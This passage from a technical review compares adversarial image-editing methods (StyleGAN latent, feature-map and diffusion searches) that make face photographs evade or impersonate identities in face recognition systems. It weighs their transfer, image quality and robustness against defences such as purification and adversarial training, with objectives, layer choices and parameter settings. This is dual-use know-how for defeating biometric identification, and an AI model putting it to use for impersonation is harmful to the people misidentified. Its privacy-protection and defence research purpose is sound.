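As in GIFT, using feature maps kept the pictures closer to the originals, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.186 for the residual edit and 0.267 for the latent edit. The same caution about inversion applies, because e4e copies had an LPIPS of about 0.20 before any adversarial change in Lopez and colleagues' tests. Le and Carlsson also noticed that the residual edit sometimes left small artefacts and found the latent edit more reliable in appearance, so a picture can be closer to the original and still look slightly less natural.

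In dodging, the residual edit succeeded slightly more often. Its average success rate over five recognisers was 98.9% against 97.2% on LFW, and 97.4% against 94.8% on the larger MS-Celeb-1M dataset. All these rates are close to 100%, which leaves little room for a difference. The search could also query the recogniser under attack a few times to decide when to stop, so that recogniser was not fully unseen.

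The transfer results are more informative. Le and Carlsson used each of the five recognisers in turn as the surrogate and measured how far each edit moved the face's embedding on all five. They divided each distance by that recogniser's threshold, so a value above 1 means the picture no longer matches its subject. On the surrogate, their rounded figures average 1.5 for the residual edit and 1.1 for the latent edit. On the other four recognisers, both edits average 1.2.

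These averages suggest that the latent and residual edits transfer about equally well, although Le and Carlsson describe the residual edit as more transferable. The added freedom of the feature maps increased the effect on the surrogate but added almost nothing to the effect on other recognisers. It also didn't reduce transfer, which agrees with Li and colleagues' view that F can keep transferability high. The comparison is imperfect because the latent edits followed a chosen attribute, such as age or a beard, and the residual edits did not.

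Qiu and colleagues reconstruct the people a classifier was trained on without starting from a photograph, so any benefit from feature maps in their experiments cannot come from a better inversion. Adding feature maps to the search made the reconstructions more recognisable to a separate model and improved FID. But their method optimises the style vectors alone first and then optimises them together with the feature maps, so the search that included feature maps also ran for more steps.

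They also limited how far the feature maps could move, to prevent unrealistic pictures. Without the limit, accuracy on the separate model fell only from 94.7% to 94.5%, and FID rose only from 37.46 to 37.53. At least in this task, a search over feature maps did not need a strict limit to avoid poor images. However, their search began with feature maps that the generator had computed, while GIFT begins with maps fitted to a photograph.

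Whether feature maps improved FID depended on the generator. Qiu and colleagues compared their method with PPA, an earlier method that searches only style vectors. With a StyleGAN2 trained on photographs, feature maps improved FID in both of the main comparisons. With one trained on faces in artworks, they made FID worse in four out of five comparisons, even though the separate model recognised the intended person much more often. In one case, that model's accuracy rose from 62.8% to 94.9% while FID worsened from 62.5 to 68.1. Feature maps can help a search reach a particular face that the generator would not normally produce, but they do not always make the images more realistic.

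## Does it matter which layers or features are searched?

A search can be limited to part of a space. W offers little choice, because one vector controls every layer. In W+, a program can change some of the 18 style vectors and freeze the others, and in F it can change the feature map, the later style vectors or both. In the tests so far, searching more layers has fooled unseen recognisers more often, but the early layers also control much of what makes a face recognisable to people.

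### Searching only the later layers

*CLIP2Protect* (Shamshad, Naseer and Nandakumar, 2023) disguises adversarial changes as makeup. It takes a photograph and a short description of a makeup style, such as "red lipstick". The e4e encoder first converts the photograph into a W+ code close to W. The generator is then fine-tuned for 450 steps so that this code reproduces the photograph closely, as in pivotal tuning. In one example, a commercial recognition service was far more confident after this tuning that the generated copy matched the photograph.

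The search then freezes the early layers and changes only the style vectors of layers 8 to 18. In the original StyleGAN, these are the last of the middle layers and all ten fine ones. They mainly set colour and texture, so the pose and the shape of the face should stay almost the same. That leaves 5,632 of the 9,216 numbers in W+. With x for the photograph, t for the target's picture and w₀ for the starting code, the search reduces

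cos( f(G(w)), f(x) ) − cos( f(G(w)), f(t) ) + 0.5 L_clip + 0.01 ‖w − w₀‖

where several surrogates supply the cosines. The cosine terms move the picture's embedding away from the original person and towards the target, while GIFT's objective only moves it towards the target.

L_clip ties the change to the makeup description. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and text into vectors in a shared space. Let ΔT be the vector for the makeup description minus the vector for the word "face", and ΔI the vector for the edited picture minus the vector for the original. Then

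L_clip = 1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT)

which is smallest when the picture has changed in the way the words describe. Without this term, some of the pictures had visible artefacts.

The last term penalises the distance the code moves. Shamshad and colleagues varied its weight and kept the rest of the method the same:

| Weight of the distance penalty | FID | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.6 | 31.2% |
| 0.1 | 21.4 | 39.0% |
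| 0.05 | 25.2 | 57.4% |
| 0.01 (their usual setting) | 27.8 | 76.2% |
| 0.005 | 30.1 | 83.8% |
| 0.0001 | 38.4 | 90.0% |
| 0 | 43.2 | 93.6% |

Success rises by 62 points as the penalty is reduced to zero, with the early layers frozen throughout. Searching the later layers can therefore succeed very often if the search is allowed to change the picture enough. For the same reason, comparing two methods at one setting each provides little evidence about their layers or spaces unless both change the picture by about the same amount.

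The later layers seem to be more useful for dodging than for impersonation. In the paper's *Supplementary Material* (2023), dodging succeeds in 80.4% of verification tests on average, compared with 64.9% for impersonation in the main paper. The datasets differ slightly, but the gap also appears for FaceNet on CelebA-HQ alone, where dodging succeeds in 93.5% of tests and impersonation in 41.7%. The opposite is true for MobileFace, at 62.8% for dodging and 75.3% for impersonation, so the recogniser matters as well as the goal.

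Inversion accounts for almost none of the impersonation success. Shamshad and colleagues found that 5.7% of the inverted copies already matched the target, compared with 4.6% of the untouched photographs. They don't report this baseline for dodging.

### What the early layers add

Li and colleagues compared a "global" search over all layers with a "local" search over the later layers that control makeup. They ran each search against one face recogniser, tested the resulting images on three others, and concluded that images from the global search transfer much better. They present the results only as charts, and they don't state in the main text which latent space they used or how much each search changed the picture.

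Some advantage is to be expected. Let g_l be the gradient of the surrogate's score with respect to the style vector of layer l. A small step of length r can improve the score by at most

r √( Σ ‖g_l‖² )

where the sum covers the layers that the search may change. If the frozen layers account for three quarters of the full sum, a search of the later layers makes only half as much progress with a step of the same length.

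The layers that CLIP2Protect freezes could well account for a large share of a face's identity. *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (2022), which describes a method for reconstructing the faces a classifier was trained on, reports that layers 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 of StyleGAN contribute most to identity. CLIP2Protect freezes all five of these layers.

People also rely on the features that these layers control to recognise a face. When Shamshad and colleagues searched every layer, the success rate rose, but the example face no longer looked like the same person. GIFT needs its segmentation penalty for the same reason. Some of the global search's extra success may therefore come from turning the face into someone else's. That change would transfer well to unseen recognisers, but it would be useless to someone who wants a recognisable photograph of themselves.

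Later papers criticise GIFT's global changes. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) says that GIFT transfers better than earlier methods but often leaves artefacts and alters the face unrealistically. *Machine Pareidolia* (Le and Woo, 2026) warns that searches of this kind can change the lighting or colour saturation of the whole picture, because a latent code mixes many features. Both teams propose rival methods, so they have a reason to stress GIFT's faults.

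Searching only the later layers can still change parts of the image outside the face, because a style vector acts in the same way at every position. A change meant for the lips can also affect the wall behind them. Li and colleagues say that CLIP2Protect significantly damages backgrounds.

### How much of GIFT's lead comes from F?

Li and colleagues report an average impersonation success of 89.7% for GIFT and 64.9% for CLIP2Protect, with FIDs of 31.2 and 46.3. GIFT searches F and CLIP2Protect searches W+, but the methods differ in many other ways:

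| | CLIP2Protect | GIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | W+, from e4e | F, from an encoder and 1,200 optimisation steps |
| Generator | Fine-tuned for each photograph | Unchanged |
| What the search changes | Style vectors of layers 8 to 18 | Feature map and all later style vectors |
| Guidance | Makeup description | None |
| Limit on the change | Distance penalty on the code | Segmentation penalty on the picture |
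| Adversarial aim | Towards the target, away from the original | Towards the target |
| Search length | 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 | 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.002 |

Several of these differences could raise GIFT's success rate regardless of which space it searches. Its feature map replaces some of the early layers that CLIP2Protect freezes, so GIFT can change the shape of the face. It also doesn't have to make the result look like a particular style of makeup. But CLIP2Protect takes larger steps and starts from a fine-tuned generator, which should help it.

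Li and colleagues' own comparison of spaces suggests that using F explains only part of the FID gap between the two methods. Replacing W+ with F lowered FID by about 9 points in that comparison, while the methods differ by 15. In their charts, success rates are higher for F than for W+ but highest for W, so the lead in transfer can't come from a property unique to F.

GIFT's lead also varies widely between recognisers. On LADN it is 3 points for IRSE50 (94.6% against 91.6%) and 45 points for IR152 (98.2% against 53.3%). Across the two datasets, IR152 accounts for nearly half of GIFT's average lead.

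The success rates and FID that Li and colleagues list for CLIP2Protect may come from different sets of pictures. All eight success rates are identical to those in Shamshad and colleagues' paper, which averages over five makeup styles. But Li and colleagues averaged the FID over ten text prompts and got 46.3, while Shamshad and colleagues reported 26.6. A higher FID is worse, and 46.3 is higher than even the 43.2 that Shamshad and colleagues measured with no distance penalty, so the two teams probably used different prompts, reference pictures or procedures.

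CLIP2Protect has a better FID than GIFT when the figure comes from CLIP2Protect's own paper. With a penalty weight of 0.005, it also comes close to GIFT on both measures (83.8% and 30.1). That test seems to have been easier than the main one, because CLIP2Protect's usual setting scored 76.2% in it and 64.9% in the main test. Even so, the two methods could be much closer than in the headline figures.

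Differences in testing add to the doubt. Shamshad and colleagues say they align and crop each face before recognition, whereas GIFT's released attack code shrinks the whole photograph. Shamshad and colleagues also use one picture of the target for the search and a different one for the test, which makes it harder for an attack to succeed. Li and colleagues use the same set of targets but don't say in their main text whether they keep the two pictures separate.

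GIFT seems to have a real advantage in impersonation. In identification, which needs no match threshold, the target was the top match for 57.1% of GIFT's pictures and 18.2% of CLIP2Protect's. The galleries differed slightly, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

To find out what F contributes, a researcher could run three searches from the same F code. The first would change only the feature map, the second only the later style vectors, and the third both. Each search would stop at the same LPIPS distance from the starting picture.

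### Changing features while keeping the style code

Le and Carlsson come closest to such a test with StyleAdv, which can edit either a photograph's style code or its residual (the detail lost in inversion). The residual edit works on the generator's 64 × 64 feature maps. An encoder reads the residual and produces two values, a and b, for every map and position. The generator then replaces each feature value h with

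h′ = h(1 + a) + b

so a strengthens or weakens the feature at that position and b shifts it.

This layer has about 2.1 million feature values, but the search cannot set them independently. It changes the residual picture, which has about 197,000 numbers at the encoder's working size of 256 × 256 pixels, similar to the roughly 138,000 numbers in F with a 16 × 16 map. Every change also passes through an encoder trained to restore missing detail, which may favour plausible changes. GIFT's feature map doesn't have this constraint.

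The residual edit stayed closer to the original photographs than the style edit and had higher dodging success in nine of ten verification tests, all except FaceNet on LFW. When recognisers had to identify a face among 10,000 people from MS-Celeb-1M, they still ranked the right person first for 1.7% to 6.5% of the residual edits and 3.3% to 8.9% of the style edits. The residual edit had the lower rate against four of the five recognisers.

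The transfer results are less favourable to it. The table gives them for each recogniser, again as distances divided by the match threshold, so a picture with a value above 1 no longer matches its subject. Each value is the average of Le and Carlsson's rounded figures for the four cases in which a different recogniser guided the edit.

| Tested recogniser | Residual edit, guided by the same recogniser | Residual edit, guided by others | Style edit, guided by the same recogniser | Style edit, guided by others |
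|---|---|---|---|---|
| CurricularFace | 1.8 | 1.38 | 1.3 | 1.40 |
| FaceNet | 1.5 | 1.28 | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| ArcFace (IR152) | 1.7 | 1.33 | 1.2 | 1.30 |
| ArcFace (IRSE50) | 1.3 | 1.10 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| MobileFaceNet | 1.2 | 1.08 | 1.0 | 1.10 |

Residual edits had their largest effect on the recogniser that guided the search, as expected if the search partly overfits to that recogniser. Their advantage over the other kind of edit is confined to it, since the two kinds differ by at most 0.03 on other recognisers.

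More strangely, the style edits affected a recogniser less when it guided them than when other recognisers did. The stopping rule could explain this. If Le and Carlsson's search queried the tested recogniser here and stopped once the picture no longer matched, a value above 1 mostly means that the search continued until it succeeded. Poor transfer would then show up as extra steps and larger changes to the picture, which the table doesn't record.

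The two edits also use different optimisers, learning rates and loss weights. LPIPS has a weight of 1 in both objectives, but the weight on changing the recogniser's embedding is 0.2 to 1 for style edits and 1 to 10 for residual edits. The residual edit's stronger effect on its own surrogate may therefore come partly from the higher weight on changing the embedding.

StyleAdv doesn't settle how W, W+ and S compare. Le and Carlsson say they discuss the trade-offs between latent spaces, but their experiments compare editing tools, attributes and the two kinds of edit. The appendices, which cover the residual encoder, the settings and further recognition results, don't test the style spaces against each other either.

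### Searching near chosen attributes

The style edit can also follow a chosen attribute, such as a beard. Le and Carlsson start with the photograph's code w and a second code w_a that has the attribute, and blend them:

w′ = α ⊙ w + (1 − α) ⊙ w_a

The search adjusts α, which has a separate value for each number in the latent code, so it can apply the change by different amounts in different layers. Searching without an attribute was faster, but in the paper's examples it sometimes altered the person's appearance noticeably, while attribute-guided edits kept a closer resemblance.

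Le and Carlsson found that attributes which help with dodging are often poor for impersonation. With StyleFlow, one of the two editing tools they tried, adding a beard or making the person bald moved the embedding furthest from the original, but changing age or head pose brought it closest to a target. They suggest that dodging benefits from making a face more generic, while impersonation requires the distinctive features of one person.

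Attribute labels can be misleading, however. With StyleCLIP, the other tool, purple hair was the most successful attribute for impersonation. Hair colour does little to identify a person, so the search probably used other changes that came with the purple hair.

*Adv-Attribute* (Jia, Yin and colleagues, 2022) searches around five attributes at once: smiling, glasses, a moustache, blur and pale skin. Each has a direction of 512 numbers in StyleGAN's latent space. A small network for each attribute compares the surrogate's internal features for the original and target faces, and uses the difference to add an adversarial change to the direction. A penalty keeps the result close to the original direction. The search therefore covers directions near the original five, and can make changes that are not purely smiles or moustaches.

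At each training step, Jia and colleagues' method updates whichever of five attributes currently helps the impersonation most. They trained it with two recognisers and tested it on a third, using 1,000 pairs of faces from each of two datasets. The altered faces matched the target in 44.3% to 46.3% of cases on IR152, about 50% on MobileFace and about 32% on FaceNet. Without this selection rule, the rates fell by only 0.6 to 3.8 percentage points, so most of the success didn't depend on which attribute the method updated at each step.

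These rates are well below GIFT's, but the tests used different pairs and one fewer surrogate. Changing more of the face also may not always improve transfer. *Generating Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Patch via Attention-guided Adversarial Inpainting* (2023) reports that its patches, which cover a small part of the picture, transferred better than Adv-Attribute's whole-face edits. The paper suggests the small area is the reason. However, the two methods also generate their changes differently, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between GIFT and CLIP2Protect.

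## How do StyleGAN latents compare with diffusion latents, and do defences stop them?

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. Stable Diffusion, which several newer methods for altering faces use, does this in a compressed version of the picture called the diffusion latent. An autoencoder then converts the latent into pixels. For a 512 × 512 picture, the latent is a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, or 16,384 numbers. Each cell mainly affects a patch of 8 × 8 pixels, so the latent is more like a small copy of the picture than a StyleGAN style vector, where one number can change the whole face. Stable Diffusion learned from pictures of every kind, so its latent has no special connection to age, pose or other features of faces. The latent is laid out like a feature map in F, but F's feature map passes through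 layers that learned to draw only faces.

Diffusion latents reproduce photographs well. In *DiffPrivate*, Le and Carlsson (2025) found that Stable Diffusion copied fine details better than StyleGAN, and that their altered pictures kept things like hats, hands and phones. A search in a diffusion latent can therefore start from a close copy of the photograph without the long inversion that StyleGAN often needs.

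### BOUNDSTYLE and DiffPrivate

Shapira and colleagues compared a StyleGAN search with a diffusion search on seven recognisers. Their own method, BOUNDSTYLE, uses StyleGAN3 and inverts a photograph with an encoder and optimisation, then applies pivotal tuning. It then runs the dodging search, which can move the latent code by at most β. Each step is at least as long as β, so most searches probably end at the limit.

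BOUNDSTYLE is described only as searching "StyleGAN3's latent space", which could mean W or W+. The difference matters because a given β allows much larger changes in W than in W+.

The diffusion method was DiffPrivate, which has two versions. The one that fits Shapira and colleagues' description changes Stable Diffusion's latent. It first finds noisy latents and learns a text input that together let the model rebuild the photograph. An optimiser then changes the latent so that the surrogate identifies the face as a different person's. A mask confines the changes to the face, and a penalty preserves its structure. Shapira and colleagues also limited how far the latent could move.

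They tested dodging on 216 pairs of face photographs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face. Their transfer score T is the success rate on unseen recognisers divided by the rate on the surrogate. The table gives the results at the largest changes they allowed. The last column is a rough estimate of the success rate on unseen recognisers, calculated by multiplying the average success rate on the surrogate by T.

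| Dataset | Method | Success on surrogate | Transfer score T | Estimated success on unseen recognisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | BOUNDSTYLE | 54% | 0.76 | 41% |
| LFW | DiffPrivate | 65% | 0.43 | 28% |
| VGG-Face | BOUNDSTYLE | 63% | 0.86 | 54% |
| VGG-Face | DiffPrivate | 84% | 0.68 | 57% |

BOUNDSTYLE has a higher transfer score than DiffPrivate on both datasets, but on VGG-Face the two probably fool unseen recognisers about equally often, because DiffPrivate starts with a higher success rate and loses more of it in transfer. On LFW, DiffPrivate transfers especially badly to SwinT, a transformer. SwinT still recognised 90% to 97% of the faces when a convolutional network guided the search, compared with 49% when SwinT itself guided it.

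BOUNDSTYLE's lead would probably have been smaller if DiffPrivate had not stopped as soon as it fooled the surrogate in the main comparison. Stopping that early can leave a picture only just past the threshold. Shapira and colleagues also ran DiffPrivate on LFW without early stopping, to check whether longer searches overfit the surrogate. The transfer score rose from 0.53 after 20 steps to 0.61 after 70, so there was no sign of overfitting. They caution that these scores are not directly comparable with those in the main comparison, but even the lowest is well above the 0.43 reported there.

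Poor copies may have raised the scores on VGG-Face. After a DiffPrivate change of length 1, average accuracy was still 99% on LFW but 74% on VGG-Face, where clean photographs scored 99%. Many of the VGG-Face copies may have been poor before the search changed them much. Every recogniser can fail on a poor copy, which looks like perfect transfer. The tables give no results for unedited copies, so the size of this effect is hard to tell.

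BOUNDSTYLE may also have changed the faces more than DiffPrivate did, which could have raised its transfer score. At these limits, people found BOUNDSTYLE's faces harder to match to the originals than DiffPrivate's.

Le and Carlsson found the opposite ranking when they compared DiffPrivate with StyleAdv, their earlier StyleGAN method. On CelebA-HQ, DiffPrivate's pictures avoided a match on three unseen recognisers in 86.5% to 98.0% of cases, compared with 41.5% to 75.5% for StyleAdv's. DiffPrivate's pictures also stayed closer to the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.05 against StyleAdv's 0.14.

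Several differences could explain this. DiffPrivate's search could check its pictures against a second recogniser before stopping, which favours changes that transfer. Le and Carlsson also used a stricter match threshold, which makes dodging easier. They allowed one false match in 1,000, while Shapira and colleagues allowed one in 100. StyleAdv is a different method from BOUNDSTYLE and starts from less accurate copies. Neither experiment shows how much the latent space contributes.

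### Does the diffusion search rely on fine noise?

Shapira and colleagues found evidence that DiffPrivate relies on faint pixel patterns as well as visible changes to the face. They subtracted each original photograph from its altered version and used a Fourier transform to separate coarse patterns from fine ones. More than 90% of the difference lay within a frequency radius of about 15 for BOUNDSTYLE (patterns that repeat up to about 15 times across the picture) and about 30 for DiffPrivate. This is fairly weak evidence by itself, because the difference also includes fine detail that the autoencoder loses when it copies a photograph.

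Filters provide a better test. JPEG compression and blurring weaken fine patterns but hardly affect age, pose or lighting. If a filter makes the recogniser match the face again, fine patterns were probably causing some of the error. Filters raised a ResNet recogniser's accuracy by at most 6.0 percentage points against BOUNDSTYLE, compared with up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate. With another recogniser, RepVGG, reducing the number of colour levels raised accuracy on the strongest DiffPrivate edits from 38.0% to 69.9%.

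Training on pixel noise gave a similar result. When Shapira and colleagues added it to their other training, accuracy rose by up to 9.3 points against DiffPrivate, but changed by only −1.2 to +0.9 points against BOUNDSTYLE.

The Stable Diffusion version produces fine patterns partly because Le and Carlsson wanted changes that people would not notice, so they looked for features that affect a recogniser without a matching visible change. But when Shaar and colleagues searched the latent of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, the changes were mostly coarse. How fine the changes are probably depends on the search's objective and limits as well as the latent space.

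### Could a search in F have the same weakness?

No study appears to have run these filter tests on a search in F, so what follows is inference. Like Stable Diffusion's latent, F is spatial. A 64 × 64 feature map in F has the same grid as that latent does for a 512-pixel picture, but it has 512 numbers in each cell instead of four. That should be enough freedom to create fine patterns that only a recogniser responds to. Such patterns should be less likely with a 16 × 16 map, because it is coarser and more of StyleGAN's trained face-drawing layers come after it.

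StyleAdv's residual edit, which acts on 64 × 64 feature maps, provides the closest evidence. Le and Carlsson applied six filters to the edited pictures and measured the distance between each picture's embedding and the original's. The average distance was 0.42 without a filter, 0.41 after JPEG compression and 0.43 after random noise. The edit therefore didn't depend much on fine patterns, even though it used large feature maps.

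GIFT might behave differently because it changes its feature map directly, but its random resizing and noise should discourage changes that a filter can remove. Running the same filters on GIFT's images would show which effect is stronger.

### What newer diffusion methods claim

DiffAIM, which Wang and colleagues propose as an improvement on GIFT, changes the latent repeatedly while the diffusion model removes noise, but only in the later steps, to limit damage to the picture. They found that using a recogniser to push the face away from its original identity often caused visible artefacts, so they push the diffusion model's internal features away from those of the original and use recognisers only to move the face towards the target. They report better transfer and image quality than earlier methods.

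A diffusion model can also remove the adversarial change that a search makes, because it is trained to remove noise from images and may treat the change as noise. Salar, Liu and colleagues (*Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification*, 2025) blame this effect for the low success of earlier diffusion methods. They weaken it by learning an extra input to the model that helps preserve the adversarial change. StyleGAN has no denoising steps, so a search in W, W+ or F doesn't face this problem.

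*Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses FLUX, a newer model that follows a nearly straight path from noise to a picture. Flux-Guard first makes an edit that the user describes in words, such as adding glasses, and then changes the latent to impersonate a target. It weakens the attack when the picture starts to look too different. The table compares it with three other diffusion methods, including Adv-Diffusion and DiffProtect, and with CLIP2Protect, which searches W+.

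| Method | Generator | Success on CelebA-HQ | Success on LADN | FID | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP2Protect | StyleGAN | 61.9% | 50.6% | 28.1 | 0.55 |
| Adv-Diffusion | Diffusion | 56.8% | 32.6% | 30.5 | 0.51 |
| DiffProtect | Diffusion | 58.5% | 39.2% | 25.1 | 0.83 |
| Salar and colleagues | Diffusion | 78.2% | 73.5% | 25.7 | 0.78 |
| Flux-Guard | Diffusion | 86.5% | 75.6% | 25.2 | 0.83 |

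Two of the diffusion methods succeeded less often than CLIP2Protect, so using a diffusion model doesn't guarantee better transfer. The best diffusion methods did much better, but the table leaves out GIFT, the main method that searches F. In Li and colleagues' own tests, GIFT succeeded in about 86% of cases on CelebA-HQ and more than 90% on LADN. It also made the target the top match for 57.1% of pictures, close to the 58.5% that Wang and colleagues report for Flux-Guard in a similar identification test.

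These figures come from different papers, so we can't tell from them which method is better. Flux-Guard's tests also use the four copied thresholds that Parlayıcı and colleagues criticised. Among unedited CelebA-HQ photographs, 23.1% matched the target on MobileFace and 12.7% on IRSE50, far above the intended 1%. Still, the results give little reason to think diffusion methods now transfer better than a search in F.

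*DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) reports an average impersonation success of 84.9%. It criticises methods based on generators like StyleGAN because they can only make images within the range the generator learned, and often need retraining for each new target. The retraining criticism doesn't apply to GIFT, which only has to run a new search. DiffAttack itself trains a small set of extra weights in the diffusion model for every pair of faces. Because this changes the generator rather than choosing a latent directly, its results are little help in judging which latent space is best.

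Xiao and colleagues' patches suggest that staying within the generator's range can also help an image transfer to models other than the surrogate. A diffusion model can make a wider range of images, but some of the additional ones may fool only the surrogate.

### Filters and purification

DiffPure is a defence that adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, which can also erase adversarial patterns. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy by up to 36.6 percentage points against DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6.0 points against BOUNDSTYLE. A face that StyleGAN has made older or turned slightly still looks like an ordinary face, so DiffPure has little to remove. DiffPure can also change details that the recogniser needs, which may explain the drop in accuracy.

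Le and Carlsson also found that StyleGAN edits survived DiffPure better than diffusion edits did. On CelebA-HQ, 60% of StyleAdv's pictures still avoided a match after purification, compared with 35% of DiffPrivate's. Three pixel-noise methods lost all their protection.

The two teams report different findings on simpler filters. In Le and Carlsson's tests, DiffPrivate kept a protection rate of at least 92% on CelebA-HQ under each of six filters, including JPEG compression and blurring. Le and Carlsson's searches may have moved the pictures further past the match threshold, so that a filter could weaken the change without restoring the match. Shapira and colleagues limited the size of the change and used a threshold that makes dodging harder.

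In Wang and colleagues' impersonation tests, Flux-Guard kept the highest success rate of the methods compared under three filters and DiffPure. Diffusion edits can therefore be fairly robust too, at least compared with other edits made for the same purpose.

### Training recognisers on StyleGAN edits

Filters try to restore the original picture, whereas adversarial training teaches the recogniser to identify the altered one. Shapira and colleagues call their version STYLEAT. They started with existing recognisers and 52,269 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same person. During training, a short BOUNDSTYLE search alters one photograph, and the recogniser learns to reduce

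max(0, cos( f(n), f(a) ) − cos( f(p), f(a) ) + μ)

Here a is the altered picture, p is the other photograph of the same person, and n is the most similar picture of someone else in the current batch. The loss is zero when a is closer to p than to n by at least the margin μ. Training also includes clean photographs, to preserve accuracy on them, and altered pictures with added pixel noise.

The table shows how often a ResNet recogniser still matched the altered faces to their subjects. For each test, Shapira and colleagues ran a new search with full access to the recogniser being tested, including the hardened one.

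| Dataset | Recogniser | Clean | β = 1 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Original | 99.1% | 93.5% | 83.8% | 70.8% | 39.5% |
| LFW | STYLEAT | 99.5% | 97.7% | 91.7% | 84.3% | 50.7% |
| VGG-Face | Original | 100% | 84.0% | 72.4% | 59.6% | 34.6% |
| VGG-Face | STYLEAT | 100% | 88.5% | 81.4% | 65.4% | 35.3% |

On LFW at β = 2, training nearly halved the share of faces that evaded recognition, from 29.2% to 15.7%. At β = 3, about half still evaded it. The gains on VGG-Face were smaller and could be due to chance, with almost none at β = 3. A recogniser probably can't recognise every face at that distance without accepting pictures that people would also take for someone else.

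STYLEAT also helped against DiffPrivate, which wasn't used in training. Accuracy on the strongest DiffPrivate edits rose from 33.8% to 47.2% on LFW, but only from 17.4% to 18.1% on VGG-Face. The tests cover only dodging, so they don't show whether the training would also prevent impersonation.

Training on other kinds of attack was less useful. The DOA defence trains recognisers on patches with adversarial patterns. It raised the ResNet recogniser's accuracy against DiffPrivate by 12.9 points in one LFW test, but lowered its accuracy against BOUNDSTYLE at β = 3 by 4.1 points on LFW and 5.7 on VGG-Face. A recogniser that has learned to ignore adversarial patterns may still fail when the whole face looks older.

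### Retraining on one person's altered photographs

Le and Carlsson tested StyleAdv in a different situation, where a company collects someone's altered photographs under the correct name and trains its recogniser on them. In each of 20 trials, they chose one person at random from a set of 530, altered 70% of that person's training photographs and retrained a recogniser on everyone's photographs. They then tested it on unaltered photographs of the same person. The table gives the average error rates. Fawkes adds pixel noise, while SemanticAdv edits facial attributes.

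| Alteration | Error with the original recogniser | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| Fawkes | 61.7% | 6.4% |
| SemanticAdv | 95.1% | 27.6% |
| StyleAdv, residual edit | 98.8% | 23.0% |
| StyleAdv, style edit | 99.7% | 35.9% |

Retraining removed all of Fawkes's protection and most of StyleAdv's. Style edits kept more of their effect than residual edits, perhaps because they change a person's appearance more. With only 20 people, however, the difference between 35.9% and 23.0% could be partly due to chance. The test also left 30% of each person's training photographs unaltered, so the recogniser had some accurate examples to learn from. Someone who altered every photograph might keep more protection.

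### Can software detect the edits?

Another possible defence is a detector of synthetic images. Shapira and colleagues consider this a useful addition to a better recogniser, but not a replacement for one. A detector can flag an edited picture, but it can't identify the person in it. Rejecting every edited picture would also block people who use ordinary beauty filters. Detectors often work poorly on generators they haven't seen, and an attacker with access to the detector can search for pictures that evade it.

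How useful detection is depends on who uses it. A bank that checks identities online could ask for another photograph when a detector flags one. A company that collects photographs from social media can't, but it could send flagged ones to a recogniser trained on edited faces. Shapira and colleagues did not test detectors on BOUNDSTYLE's pictures, so their arguments don't show how often detection would work. It is also unclear whether edits in W, W+ or F would be easier to detect.

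### What happens to photographs already online?

Once someone publishes an altered photograph, other people can keep copies and try newer recognisers on them. The results of the searches against the hardened recogniser are therefore too favourable to the photograph's owner, because those searches could adjust the image to the defence, which isn't possible for copies already online.

Shapira and colleagues also tested this by making the edits against the original recogniser and then showing them to the hardened one. STYLEAT raised accuracy by up to 33.3 percentage points against BOUNDSTYLE and up to 50.9 points against DiffPrivate. The 50.9-point gain was on LFW, where a RepVGG recogniser's accuracy on the strongest DiffPrivate edits rose from 38.0% to 88.9%. Many photographs that avoid recognition today could therefore become recognisable later, even if filters have no effect on them.

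Training the STYLEAT defence took four days on eight GPUs, after about nine GPU-days of preparation. A company that collects photographs on a large scale could manage that. The company wouldn't need to know exactly which method each person used, since STYLEAT also worked on DiffPrivate. But nobody has tested STYLEAT on GIFT's pictures, so it is unclear whether edits in F would protect photographs for longer.

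A company that knows the method could also train a model to reverse the edits. Le and Carlsson acknowledge that DiffPrivate and other methods that make small adversarial changes are vulnerable to this. For stronger protection, they recommend anonymisation, which replaces the face with one that doesn't resemble the person. That makes the photograph much less useful to someone who wants friends to recognise them.

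## Do the images look natural, and do they still show the same person?

Anonymisation can produce a natural-looking portrait that lacks identity retention, meaning that viewers don't take it to show the original person. Conversely, a photograph of Anna covered in coloured noise still shows Anna but no longer looks like an ordinary photograph. A protected photograph needs to look natural and retain identity. Images used to test a recogniser's robustness need both properties too, because a recogniser that doesn't match Anna with a portrait of somebody else has made no error.

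Papers often treat whether an image looks natural and whether it still shows the same person as one question. Li and colleagues call a protected picture natural if people can't tell it from the original, which would include identity. But they measure image quality with FID, PSNR and SSIM, which do not measure identity.

### How a search can succeed by changing the person

The dodging objective doesn't require the edited picture to show Anna. Recognisers learn to give different people different embeddings, so turning her into somebody else reliably lowers the score. This is easy in W, because most codes near its normal range produce a good face. It is also possible in W+, through the coarse layers that set the shape of the face. An impersonation search can likewise succeed by making Anna really look like the target.

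Shapira and colleagues examined what their StyleGAN3 search, BOUNDSTYLE, changed at its loosest limit, β = 3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and looked at the pictures that best matched each of the top five directions. One direction made people look older, with thinner hair and more beard, and another made them look younger. Of the other three, one changed both lighting and nose shape, one changed head pose, and one changed the width of the face. Age, pose and lighting differ between photographs of one person, but an adult's nose and bone structure change little. The search therefore made some changes that a face recogniser should ignore and others that can make the image show a different person.

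A change of person also transfers well, since a recogniser with a false match rate of 1% rejects about 99% of pairs that show different people. Suppose a share q of the pictures that fool the surrogate really show someone else, and the rest fool an unseen recogniser at a rate t. The transfer score is then roughly

T = 0.99q + t(1 − q)

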